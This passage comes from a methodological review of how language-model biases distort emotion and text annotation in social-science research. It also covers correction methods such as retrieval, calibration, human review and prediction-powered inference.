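Three of the models heavily overused "disapproval". The paper's main text also says that all three overused "annoyance" by about ten points, but its detailed results show that Llama overused it by only one point.

Some of this excess comes from the number of labels the models gave. Across all 28 labels, the differences add up to about +57 points for GPT-5.4-mini, +76 for Claude, +100 for Llama and +12 for Qwen. The first three models, which were told to select all the emotions that apply, therefore seem to have given an average of between half a label and one label more per comment than the human figures include. The extra labels weren't spread evenly, as disapproval alone accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the total.

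The models may have chosen "neutral" so rarely because of their prompt, which is a simpler explanation than a prior toward negative emotions. The prompt told them to choose neutral if the text expressed no specific emotion, but it left out the raters' rule of choosing neutral when unsure.

Models agreed with people most on emotions that writers name outright. The correlation between human and model answers was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how close its name is in meaning to the texts labelled with it and how many of those texts contain a word from a standard emotion dictionary. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with how well models matched people on each emotion.

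They interpret this as a failure to infer a writer's meaning from context. However, GoEmotions raters agreed far more about gratitude than about realization, and a model can't closely match raters who disagree with one another.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for comparison with people, because models can share a bias. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), models rated how pleasant and how intense the emotion in each lyric was. Their ratings correlated strongly with one another, at 0.69 for one pair's pleasantness ratings, but less with human ratings, especially on pleasantness.

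### How labelling errors become findings

Suppose a researcher compares anger in two online communities. If π is the true share of angry posts, the share that the model reports is

reported share = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

In each of two communities, 10 percent of posts are angry, and the model detects 80 percent of them. In the first community, it also marks 5 percent of the non-angry posts as angry. In the second, where members swear at each other affectionately, it marks 15 percent of the non-angry posts as angry.

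| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry posts | 10% | 10% |
| Angry posts detected | 8% | 8% |
| Other posts marked as angry | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Reported anger | 12.5% | 21.5% |

The second community appears 72 percent angrier than the first, although the two are equally angry. The model labels 93.5 percent of posts correctly in one community and 84.5 percent in the other, and many researchers would accept this accuracy. A larger sample only makes the false difference more statistically significant.

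If the error rates are the same in both groups, the model shrinks real differences instead of inventing false ones:

reported difference = (detection rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

If a model detects an emotion in 80 percent of the texts that express it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of those that don't, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of texts shows up as 7.5 points. A small study could then miss it.

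*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and language models on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their own posts with a mood. All three kinds of method made more errors on men's posts than on women's, either by calling an emotional post neutral or by confusing positive with negative.

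To show the effect on research, the study calculated how much more emotional a group of women would appear than an equally emotional group of men. If a classifier misses 30 percent of the women's emotional posts and 40 percent of the men's, the women appear 17 percent more emotional (0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17). The apparent difference exceeded 10 percent for 48 percent of the combinations of classifier and mood, and was at most about 50 percent. For comparison, earlier research found that sadness on social media in the US rose by 40 percent after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

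These are extreme cases, since few studies compare only women with only men. With the same error rates, an increase in the share of women from 50 to 60 percent would raise the apparent level of emotion by just 1.5 percent. Human annotators also make more errors on men's text. In a separate dataset, where people described an event that had made them feel a given emotion, the majority of human annotators named the wrong emotion for 23.4 percent of men's descriptions and 18.2 percent of women's. Men may put less of what they feel into words, but the false difference between the groups would be just as large if that were the cause.

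### Conclusions that depend on the model and the prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, including one with 26 emotion categories, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses of the kind researchers test, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using several prompts per task. They counted a conclusion from a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from the human labels.

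With GPT-4o, the model labels produced a significant difference in 26.3 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, the model labels missed it 31.7 percent of the time and reversed its direction 4.3 percent of the time. The study's overall error rate gives equal weight to both situations:

(26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 ≈ 31 percent

The smallest models had an error rate of about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40 percent on average.

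Some of these errors would probably occur with any second set of labels, including human ones. Changing a few labels can move a result from just below the usual significance threshold to just above it, and error rates were highest near the threshold. Baumann and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with new human annotators, so it's unclear how much of the 31 percent is specific to models. On the other hand, they removed every text on which the annotators disagreed. Emotion datasets contain many such texts, and a model's prior influences those labels most.

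By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 69.7 percent. More detailed prompts barely reduced errors on average, and no style of prompt reliably makes results more accurate, but prompt wording still matters a great deal to an individual result.

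An audit from June 2026 gives a more concrete picture. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on tweets. According to the human labels, 67.5 percent of the tweets about abortion opposed it and 43 percent of those in a hate speech dataset were hateful. With a neutral prompt, the models reported:

| Model | Opposed to abortion | Hate speech |
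|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9% | 70.6% |

All three models undercounted opposition to abortion, which made a largely hostile set of tweets look divided. Mistral's estimate of opposition ranged from 37.1 to 53.9 percent depending on the prompt. Kotte attributes the errors to a preference for socially acceptable answers, learned in later stages of training. That explanation is plausible for the abortion tweets but fits the hate speech results less well, because two models used the harsh label far too often. The three models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training, and the abortion test had only 280 tweets.

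Zephyr's total for hate speech is exactly right only because its two kinds of error cancel out at this dataset's rate of hate speech. It missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others. On a forum where only 10 percent of posts were hateful, the same error rates would lead Zephyr to label 28 percent as hateful. A researcher who trusted the model because its total was correct here would then report nearly three times the true amount of hate speech.

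### People who review a model's labels

A common safeguard is to have people check the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they were free to ignore.

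When people worked unaided, 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels had majority support. When they saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the screen highlighted those labels in advance.

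These changes would have altered the findings. When people worked without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated, appearing in 4 excerpts. With suggestions, it appeared in 19 and tied for second most common.

The reviewed labels also made the model look better. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers hadn't changed. These people also agreed with each other more, which is normally a sign of reliable data, but this was partly because they had all seen the same suggestions. They were more confident in their work, but no faster.

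Some of the workers may have been right to change their answers. People can easily overlook a theme in a list of 20, and a suggestion can remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, reports that a model caught cases annotators had missed. For example, the model labelled the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with, so their experiment can't separate useful reminders from undue influence. *WhoSaidIt* separated them by showing people the model's labels only after they had recorded their own.

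The tasks in these studies weren't about emotion, but the same thing could easily happen in emotion labelling. Many comments fit several emotions, so a reviewer who sees a plausible suggestion has little reason to reject it. The human labels then reflect the model's prior, and later models may be trained or tested on them.

### When model labels match or beat human ones

All of these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but people may not prefer those labels when they see the alternative. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 did no better than small trained classifiers when scored against human labels. But when crowd workers saw a text with both its original human label and GPT-4's, without being told which was which, they preferred GPT-4's in 62 percent of the cases where the two differed, and in 66 percent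 on GoEmotions.

This is good evidence that many apparent errors in emotion labelling are reasonable answers, and that some of the original labels are poor. It doesn't show whose reading is right. The workers were native speakers of American English, while the GoEmotions raters were from India, so the two groups may have read the same Reddit comment differently. A model can also use a label too often even if the label is plausible each time. A reader might accept "disapproval" on every one of a hundred mildly critical comments, even if most people would have called half of them neutral.

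The broadest case that model and human labels are equivalent comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 models followed the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the researchers' average agreement was 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha). Excluding the oldest model, agreement between models and researchers on these tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement was 0.28 and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

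Models struggled with the same texts as people. On the more reliable tasks, they matched a researcher's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66 percent when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement, and that a human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct. When they clarified one codebook, agreement among the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well.

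The one task close to emotion, judging whether political speech uses emotive rhetoric, is a weak basis for extending this result to emotion data. Agreement among the researchers on it was −0.02, no better than chance, so a model could easily agree with them as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers had no training for the tasks, and GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow. However, a check with three original codebooks gave similar results.

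A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still produce a biased total. Suppose two people label 100 posts for anger and disagree on 20. Each marks 10 posts that the other doesn't, so their totals match. A model also disagrees with the first person on 20 posts, but it marks all 20 as angry. Raw agreement is 80 percent in both cases, but the model's total is 20 posts higher than the first person's. Nakamura and colleagues' results make it unreasonable to call every disagreement a model error, but they don't rule out the kind of overcounting that Inoshita and colleagues found.

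Results are mixed for more specialised or less common material. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) tested categories of evaluative language, such as expressions of judgement or appreciation. It found that models agreed with a senior linguist more than trainee linguists did, though agreement was moderate at best for both. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla. The models' agreement with human labels was low, their answers changed with the prompt, and larger models weren't consistently better. Most of the models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

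Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can be better than people at estimating what share of a group would find a comment toxic. They used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the relevant group. A model's single estimate of the share of women who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

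The reason is mostly statistical. If a share f of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of k yes-or-no ratings has an expected squared error of

f(1 − f) / k

A model's estimate is better than the average of a few human ratings if its squared error is smaller. On a comment that divides the group evenly, the average of four ratings is typically off by 25 percentage points, so a model can be quite inaccurate and still do as well. But adding annotators reduces the sampling error, while querying a model repeatedly doesn't remove its bias. The model's advantage therefore applies mainly when a researcher can afford only a few annotators, as is usual for emotion datasets.

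This finding may not conflict with the poor results on GoEmotions, because the two studies used different methods. Amin and colleagues asked models to estimate what a group would think, while Inoshita and colleagues asked models for their own labels and used the variation between repeated answers as a stand-in for human disagreement. A model might be able to predict that readers will disagree and still give the same label every time. But direct estimates haven't solved the problem for emotion so far. When Ni and colleagues asked models what share of annotators would apply a GoEmotions label, a small trained classifier was much more accurate than the models on contested texts.

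Amin and colleagues also found that on a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the target group became more specific and were generally larger for smaller racial groups. On the toxic comments, people estimated the differences between men's and non-binary people's reactions better than most models did. A model's estimates can therefore be accurate on average for each large group and still be unreliable for research on how groups differ.

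## Methods for reducing the prior's influence

Most methods for weakening a prior's influence need human labels. Researchers can put these labels in the prompt, use them to correct the model's output, train the model on them, or include them in the final estimate. The best choice depends on how many labels they have and whether each text must be labeled correctly or only the total must be accurate.

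### More demonstrations

Many-shot prompting puts hundreds or thousands of examples in a language model's prompt. Early models could read only short prompts, so researchers gave them a few dozen examples at most. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested many-shot prompting on five datasets of questions and requests, with 6 to 151 labels each, in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. Raising the number of randomly chosen examples from 10 to 1,000 increased the accuracy of a long-prompt version of Llama 2 7B by 36.8 percentage points on average.

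The extra demonstrations seem to help because some of them resemble the query, not because the model learns a better general rule. Bertsch and colleagues let the models read each demonstration alongside only its neighbours but use every demonstration when answering the query, and accuracy hardly fell. If this explanation is right, a model given a long prompt will apply an unusual rule for "neutral" only to comments that resemble one of the demonstrations.

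The order of the examples also matters. Sorting 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on the 151-label dataset by 25.7 points, so researchers should shuffle their examples. The two strongest models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving fairly early on that dataset, and part of their improvement came from giving fewer labels that weren't on the list. For small models, a handful of examples may be enough. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that a few representative examples often worked as well as more.

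None of these tasks is subjective. For emotion recognition, the main evidence is still that Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with up to 600 demonstrations, which doesn't show whether the prior weakened. Kossen and colleagues found that models never performed as well with flipped labels as with normal ones, but their prompts contained far fewer examples than current models accept.

### Retrieving similar labelled texts

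Retrieval uses an encoder to find the labelled texts most similar to each query, then puts them in the prompt. Mishra and colleagues tested this on their three political datasets, using 8 examples per query for manifestos, 10 for protest reports and 20 for violence reports. The table gives test-set F1, weighted by label frequency:

| Method | Manifestos | Protest reports | Violence reports |
|---|---|---|---|
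| Mistral 7B, codebook only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral 7B, codebook and random examples | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
| Mistral 7B, codebook and similar examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, codebook only | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, codebook and random examples | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, codebook and similar examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Vote among the similar examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

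On the violence reports, similar examples raised Mistral's score from 0.548 to 0.774, while random ones raised it only to 0.635. The method in the last row uses no language model and gives each document the most common label among its retrieved examples. This recovers 74 to 93 percent of Mistral's gain on manifestos and violence reports, so counting labels can produce much of the improvement that looks like a model learning a dataset's rules.

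The language model helps most when the retrieved examples disagree. In the quarter of violence reports where the two leading labels were closest, Mistral was right 58.4 percent of the time and the vote was right 49.3 percent of the time. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote was slightly better, with 97.7 percent right against Mistral's 96.9 percent.

This method needs a large pool of labelled texts. Mistral's gain on the violence reports relied on about 20,900 of them. That is enough to fine-tune a model instead, and Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral had reached 0.82 on the same dataset. The pool also has to resemble the new texts. Part of the gain on manifestos came from having other sentences from the same manifesto in the pool, and without them Mistral's score dropped from 0.551 to 0.483.

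Retrieval also works poorly for rare categories. In the protest data, only 12 percent of development documents labelled "demonstration" had a retrieved example with that label. Llama's F1 on protest reports, with every category weighted equally, fell from 0.480 with the codebook alone to 0.411 with examples added. Retrieval would have the same problem with a rare emotion such as grief. And if the researcher revises the codebook, the retrieved examples are still labelled under the old rules.

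On GoEmotions, giving Llama 2 70B the 25 demonstrations most similar to each comment raised its score by about 0.11 and removed the measured influence of its prior. The results with voting suggest that the model may have improved simply by following the demonstrations' labels, since similar comments tend to have similar labels.

Choosing examples carefully matters less in long prompts. On a dataset of bank customers' requests, Bertsch and colleagues found that the advantage of examples retrieved for each query over random ones shrank from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant advantage for elaborate selection methods across 18 datasets. A fixed random set also takes less computation, because the model can process it once and reuse the result for every query. Golchin, Chen and colleagues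 (2025) combine some of the advantages of both approaches in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by adding a few examples similar to each query to a much larger fixed set.

### Asking experts about disputed cases

A project with few labels can at least choose which texts its experts read. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models apply an early codebook to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. They measured disagreement on each utterance with

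D = −Σ p꜀ log₂ p꜀ / log₂ n

where p꜀ is the share of the n models that chose label c. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. Experts labelled some of the most disputed utterances and explained their choices, and a language model used these explanations to rewrite the codebook.

The models' combined labels matched the experts' 64.9 percent of the time with the rewritten codebook, compared with 57.8 percent with the codebook the experts had refined themselves over six months. The experts' input seems to have been essential, because two automatic instruction-rewriting methods, used without human labels, made the codebook worse.

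Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. If six models have the same prior and all label a dry complaint "disapproval", no expert will see the complaint. The study was also about teaching strategies, on which experts can eventually agree, whereas they may not be able to agree on emotion.

### Correcting the model's probabilities

A researcher can also leave the prompt alone and adjust the probabilities that the model gives each label. As Krishna Kumar notes, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that models favour labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels that appear near its end, and common words. Contextual calibration estimates this bias by giving the model a text with no content, such as "N/A", in place of the query. It then divides each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

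corrected pₖ = (pₖ / cₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ / cⱼ)

Here pₖ is the probability of label k for the real text and cₖ is its probability for the empty text. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Label | Empty text | Real comment | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The comment raised the probability of "neutral" by a third but that of "annoyance" by only a tenth, so the corrected answer is "neutral".

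Contextual calibration, which corrects a model's predictions using its output on an empty text such as "N/A", requires no labels beyond those already in the prompt. It assumes that an empty text should receive every label with equal probability, which is reasonable for "positive" and "negative". In an emotion scheme, however, "neutral" is arguably the right label for "N/A", so the correction would wrongly lower the probability of "neutral".

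The correction also changes the odds between two labels by the same factor for every text, so it can make a model predict "disapproval" less often but can't help it identify which mild criticisms the raters considered neutral. In multilabel tasks it may change almost nothing, because tuned models put nearly all the probability on one label at a time. If two labels have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02, the correction has to multiply the odds of the second against the first by nearly 50 to change the answer.

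With human labels, a correction can aim at the dataset's actual distribution. Inoshita and colleagues tried three on their 2,000 GoEmotions comments, repeatedly fitting each correction on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest:

- Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one fitted amount.
- Bias correction subtracts the model's average overuse of each emotion, bₖ = q̄ₖ − p̄ₖ, where q̄ₖ is the model's average rate for emotion k and p̄ₖ is the raters', and then rescales.
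- Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rates into human ones. The curve can take any shape as long as it never slopes downwards.

The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution, where lower is better:

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
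| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for the first three models, but it moved their predictions closer to the human answers on only 62 to 64 percent of comments. For Qwen3-8B, whose errors were more evenly spread over the emotions, isotonic regression and bias correction both increased the divergence, and temperature scaling reduced it by less than 1 percent. Every corrected model's divergence remained far above the 0.299 of the small classifier trained on GoEmotions.

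These corrections are limited because they change how often a model uses a label more than which texts receive it. GPT-5.4-mini used "disapproval" about 18 points too often, so bias correction subtracts about 18 points from every comment's disapproval score, including those of comments that clearly express disapproval. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but its curves can't reverse the order in which a model ranks comments for an emotion. The models' rankings for "realization" had almost nothing in common with the raters', so they contained little information that a curve could use.

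### Training classifiers on labelled data

A small classifier trained on the dataset avoids the language model's prior altogether. Such classifiers beat prompted models in most of the earlier comparisons on GoEmotions, but GoEmotions is an unusual dataset.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared trained classifiers with current systems on ten social media datasets in five languages. One of these systems, Jev, is a decision model, a type of product that companies began releasing in September 2026. It returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The table gives macro F1:

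| System | Average of ten datasets | GoEmotions | German Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no examples | 0.706 | 0.563 | 0.854 |
| Jev, no examples | 0.708 | 0.598 | 0.845 |
| Classifier trained on the same dataset | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.712 |
| Same classifier trained on another dataset | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.560 |

On average, the trained classifier scored only about one point higher than Jev, but it was far ahead on GoEmotions and far behind on the German posts. GoEmotions was the largest dataset, and the classifier's advantage tended to grow with the amount of training data, though ten datasets are too few to establish that. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that the difference on a new dataset could be about 20 points in either direction.

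The task was also easier than most in this literature because the researchers kept only joy, sadness, anger and fear, and removed texts with more than one of these emotions. The results therefore provide little evidence about schemes where labels overlap.

The last row of the table shows that a trained classifier also has a prior, which it learns from its training data. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its score fell by 16 points because it applied the first dataset's mapping from text to labels to the second. XLM-EMO, a classifier already trained on emotion data in 19 languages, fell from 0.616 to 0.596 after further training on a dataset other than the one it was tested on.

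With fewer than a thousand labelled texts, prompting can clearly outperform training a small classifier. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (Motger, Catot and Oriol, 2026) used 938 sentences for training and testing, each with up to three labels chosen from eight emotions and neutral. The best few-shot prompt, which included the annotation guidelines, scored 0.642 macro F1. Small classifiers scored 0.387 when a single model predicted all the labels and 0.450 when each label had its own model.

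Motger and colleagues then had a language model write extra reviews for the rarer emotions, and gave those emotions more weight in training. This raised the single classifier's score by 0.204, to about 0.59, and one emotion's F1 by 0.501. The classifier also labelled texts up to a thousand times faster than the language models did. But the generated reviews reflect the language model's prior about how an emotion such as "trust" is expressed, so training on them may bring that prior back into the classifier.

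Fine-tuning a language model also requires many labeled examples. On the 151-label dataset, Bertsch and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 never did better than the prompted version given the same number of examples. Fine-tuning can also make a model keep using the original labels after the definitions change.

### Training models to use demonstrations

Symbol tuning, another kind of training, makes a language model rely more on the examples in its prompt. It fine-tunes the model on many labelled datasets after replacing the label names with arbitrary ones. Happy posts might be labelled "foo" and sad posts "bar" in one prompt, and the other way round in the next. Because the names don't indicate what the labels mean, the model can only do well by using the examples. Krishna Kumar recommends it for tasks that use labels in non-standard ways. A user needs no extra labels from the new task, but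 does need access to the model's weights.

Emotion labelling needs a more selective method, because a researcher usually wants "anger" to keep most of its ordinary meaning and change only in borderline cases. A model that treats the word as an arbitrary symbol loses useful knowledge and has to relearn it from a few dozen examples.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) combines fine-tuning with in-context learning by training a model on the task itself, with demonstrations in every training prompt. In a test on yes-or-no reasoning questions, the model had to answer "no" whenever the right answer was "yes", and vice versa. The combined method did much better than prompting alone, which did very badly.

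*Spectrum Tuning* trains models on more than 90 tasks on which good answers vary, such as predicting one person's survey responses from their earlier ones. The model reads a task description and a series of examples in random order, and learns to predict each answer from the examples before it. Ordinary instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on such tasks and raised it in 7. On tasks from data sources not used in training, spectrum-tuned models matched the accuracy of their base models in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2.

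The method therefore mostly prevents the damage that instruction tuning does. Researchers using an open model might get much of the same benefit from the base version if the prompt has enough examples to make the task clear.

### Checking labels with Label-in-a-Haystack

Human labels contain mistakes, and a prior can help find them. Label-in-a-Haystack, from *Humans Hallucinate Too*, uses the test described earlier, in which the prompt contains the query and its human label. The instruction describes the usual task and doesn't mention copying. If the model's answer differs from the label in the prompt, the method flags the label as a possible error. A fuller version replaces the label with the model's answer.

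Including a label in the prompt makes a model more likely to give it, so in theory only a label that the prior makes very improbable should fail the check. The check is meant to be more tolerant than flagging every label that differs from the model's usual answer.

Chochlakis and colleagues set four tests for the method:

- Nonconformity: the model rejects some human labels, but only a small share.
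- Diversity: it accepts different annotators' labels at similar rates.
- Noise rejection: it accepts a random label only about as often as such a label happens to be reasonable.
- Rectification: when the prompt gives a random label, the model's answer is closer to the human label than to the random one.

On SemEval, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B passed every test except diversity, which the researchers tested on other datasets instead. On GoEmotions, only a few combinations of model and prompt length clearly rejected noise. On the moral comments, GPT-3.5 failed both noise rejection and rectification. In some setups, models copied random labels more often than real ones. Chochlakis and colleagues suggest this happened because the random labels always named at least one moral concern, but many of the comments had none.

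The diversity test used labels from individual annotators of GoEmotions and the moral comments. Models accepted different people's labels at similar rates, and accepted majority labels less often.

Six colleagues then judged the results without knowing which labels the models had copied. When a model had rejected a label, they also chose between that label and the model's replacement:

| Model and dataset | Copied labels judged reasonable | Rejected labels judged reasonable | Replacement preferred |
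|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, SemEval | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, SemEval | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |
| GPT-3.5, SemEval | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 70B, SemEval | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini separated reasonable labels from unreasonable ones fairly well, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B did not. The copying step helps, since the judges preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the human label in only 28 of 60 cases when it classified tweets in the ordinary way.

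The downstream results are weaker than the paper suggests. Chochlakis and colleagues trained Demux, their BERT-based classifier, on several versions of each dataset and measured its micro F1:

| Labels | GoEmotions | SemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Corrected in the training and test data | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Corrected in the training data only | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Flagged examples removed from the training data | 0.652 | 0.679 |

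The small improvement appeared only when the model had also rewritten the test labels, which makes the test easier for a classifier trained on that model's corrections. Correcting the training data made the classifier slightly worse on the original test labels. Systematic errors in the test set could explain some of this loss, but the experiment gives no evidence that the corrected labels make a better classifier.

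The method could also replace a valid minority reading with the model's own. The diversity test partly protects against this. The overlap between two GoEmotions annotators was as low as 0.433 (Jaccard), so a model that accepts most of both annotators' labels must accept some real disagreement. But an overall acceptance rate can hide how the model handles disputed cases. If an annotator gives the usual label for 90 comments and an unusual but sensible one for 10, a model that rejects exactly those 10 still accepts 90 percent of the annotator's labels.

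In the human evaluation, judges considered 6 of the 23 GoEmotions labels that GPT-4o mini rejected to be reasonable, and 12 of the 39 it rejected on SemEval. Automatic replacement would have overwritten all 18 of these labels. The judges were all male student researchers aged 20 to 28, so they may have missed readings that would make sense to other people.

In a further test, the models labelled posts containing slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. The labels in the prompt assumed either that the author belonged to the group or that they didn't. The models picked up on both perspectives to some extent, but did noticeably worse when the labels assumed that the author belonged. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive settings. As a safer use of the method, they suggest showing a flagged text to the original annotator again and letting that person decide.

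### Correcting the estimate instead of the labels

A researcher who only needs a total or an average doesn't have to fix individual labels. Prediction-powered inference has a model label the whole collection and people label a random sample of it, then uses the sample to estimate how far off the model is. For an average, the estimator is

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σᵢ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σⱼ [Yⱼ − λf(Xⱼ)]

The first sum covers N texts that only the model has labelled, and the second covers n texts that both the model and people have labelled. The model's label is f(X), the human label is Y, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the human labels.

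In the earlier example of the community of friendly swearers, 10 percent of posts are angry but the model reports 21.5 percent. Suppose the model labels 10,000 posts, and people label a random sample of another 400. People mark 45 of the 400 as angry, or 11.25 percent. The model correctly marks 36 of those 45 and wrongly marks 53 others, so it labels 89 of the same 400 posts as angry, or 22.25 percent.

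With λ = 1, the estimate is the model's total plus the average error in the sample:

21.5 + (11.25 − 22.25) = 10.5 percent

This removes nearly all of the false anger. But the model makes so many errors that the estimate is less precise than one from the 400 human labels alone, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.6. The best λ is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 11.0 percent with a standard error of 1.4 points. Without a model, the researcher would need about 520 human labels to be that precise. If the model wrongly marked 5 percent of the other posts instead of 15, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 720 human labels.

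The method therefore protects against a strong prior but doesn't make a poor model useful. It also requires a random sample, or at least one in which each post's chance of selection is known. To compare two communities, a researcher needs a human-labeled sample from each, because a model's errors can differ between them. Rare emotions remain difficult, since 400 random posts may include none that express grief.

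The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) object that subjective tasks often have no single truth to correct towards. They estimate a separate average for each group of annotators, such as people over 50. They also collect a larger share of the human labels from groups for which the model is likely to be wrong, then weight each label to correct for the uneven sampling.

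They tested this on 1,000 ratings of how polite an email was and 1,000 of how offensive a Reddit comment was, comparing each estimate with the group's average in the full data. The table shows GPT-5.2's results for offensiveness over 20 trials. Coverage is how often the confidence interval contained the group's actual average, and the goal was at least 90 percent:

| Method | Coverage | Average error (points) | Error for people over 50 (points) |
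|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, few-shot | 53.3% | 14.21 | over 24 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 95.0% | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| With extra labels for difficult groups | 95.0% | 6.04 | 5.24 |

Without examples, the model's coverage was 11.7 percent, and telling it to answer as a member of the group raised that to only 13.3 percent. Both corrected methods reached the goal. Sending more labels to difficult groups slightly reduced the error for people over 50 but raised the average error across age groups. On politeness, the error for people over 50 fell from 13.63 to 11.23 points, while the average rose from 6.35 to 7.10. With a fixed budget, more labels for one group mean fewer for the others, so a researcher has to decide which groups' views the study most needs to measure well.
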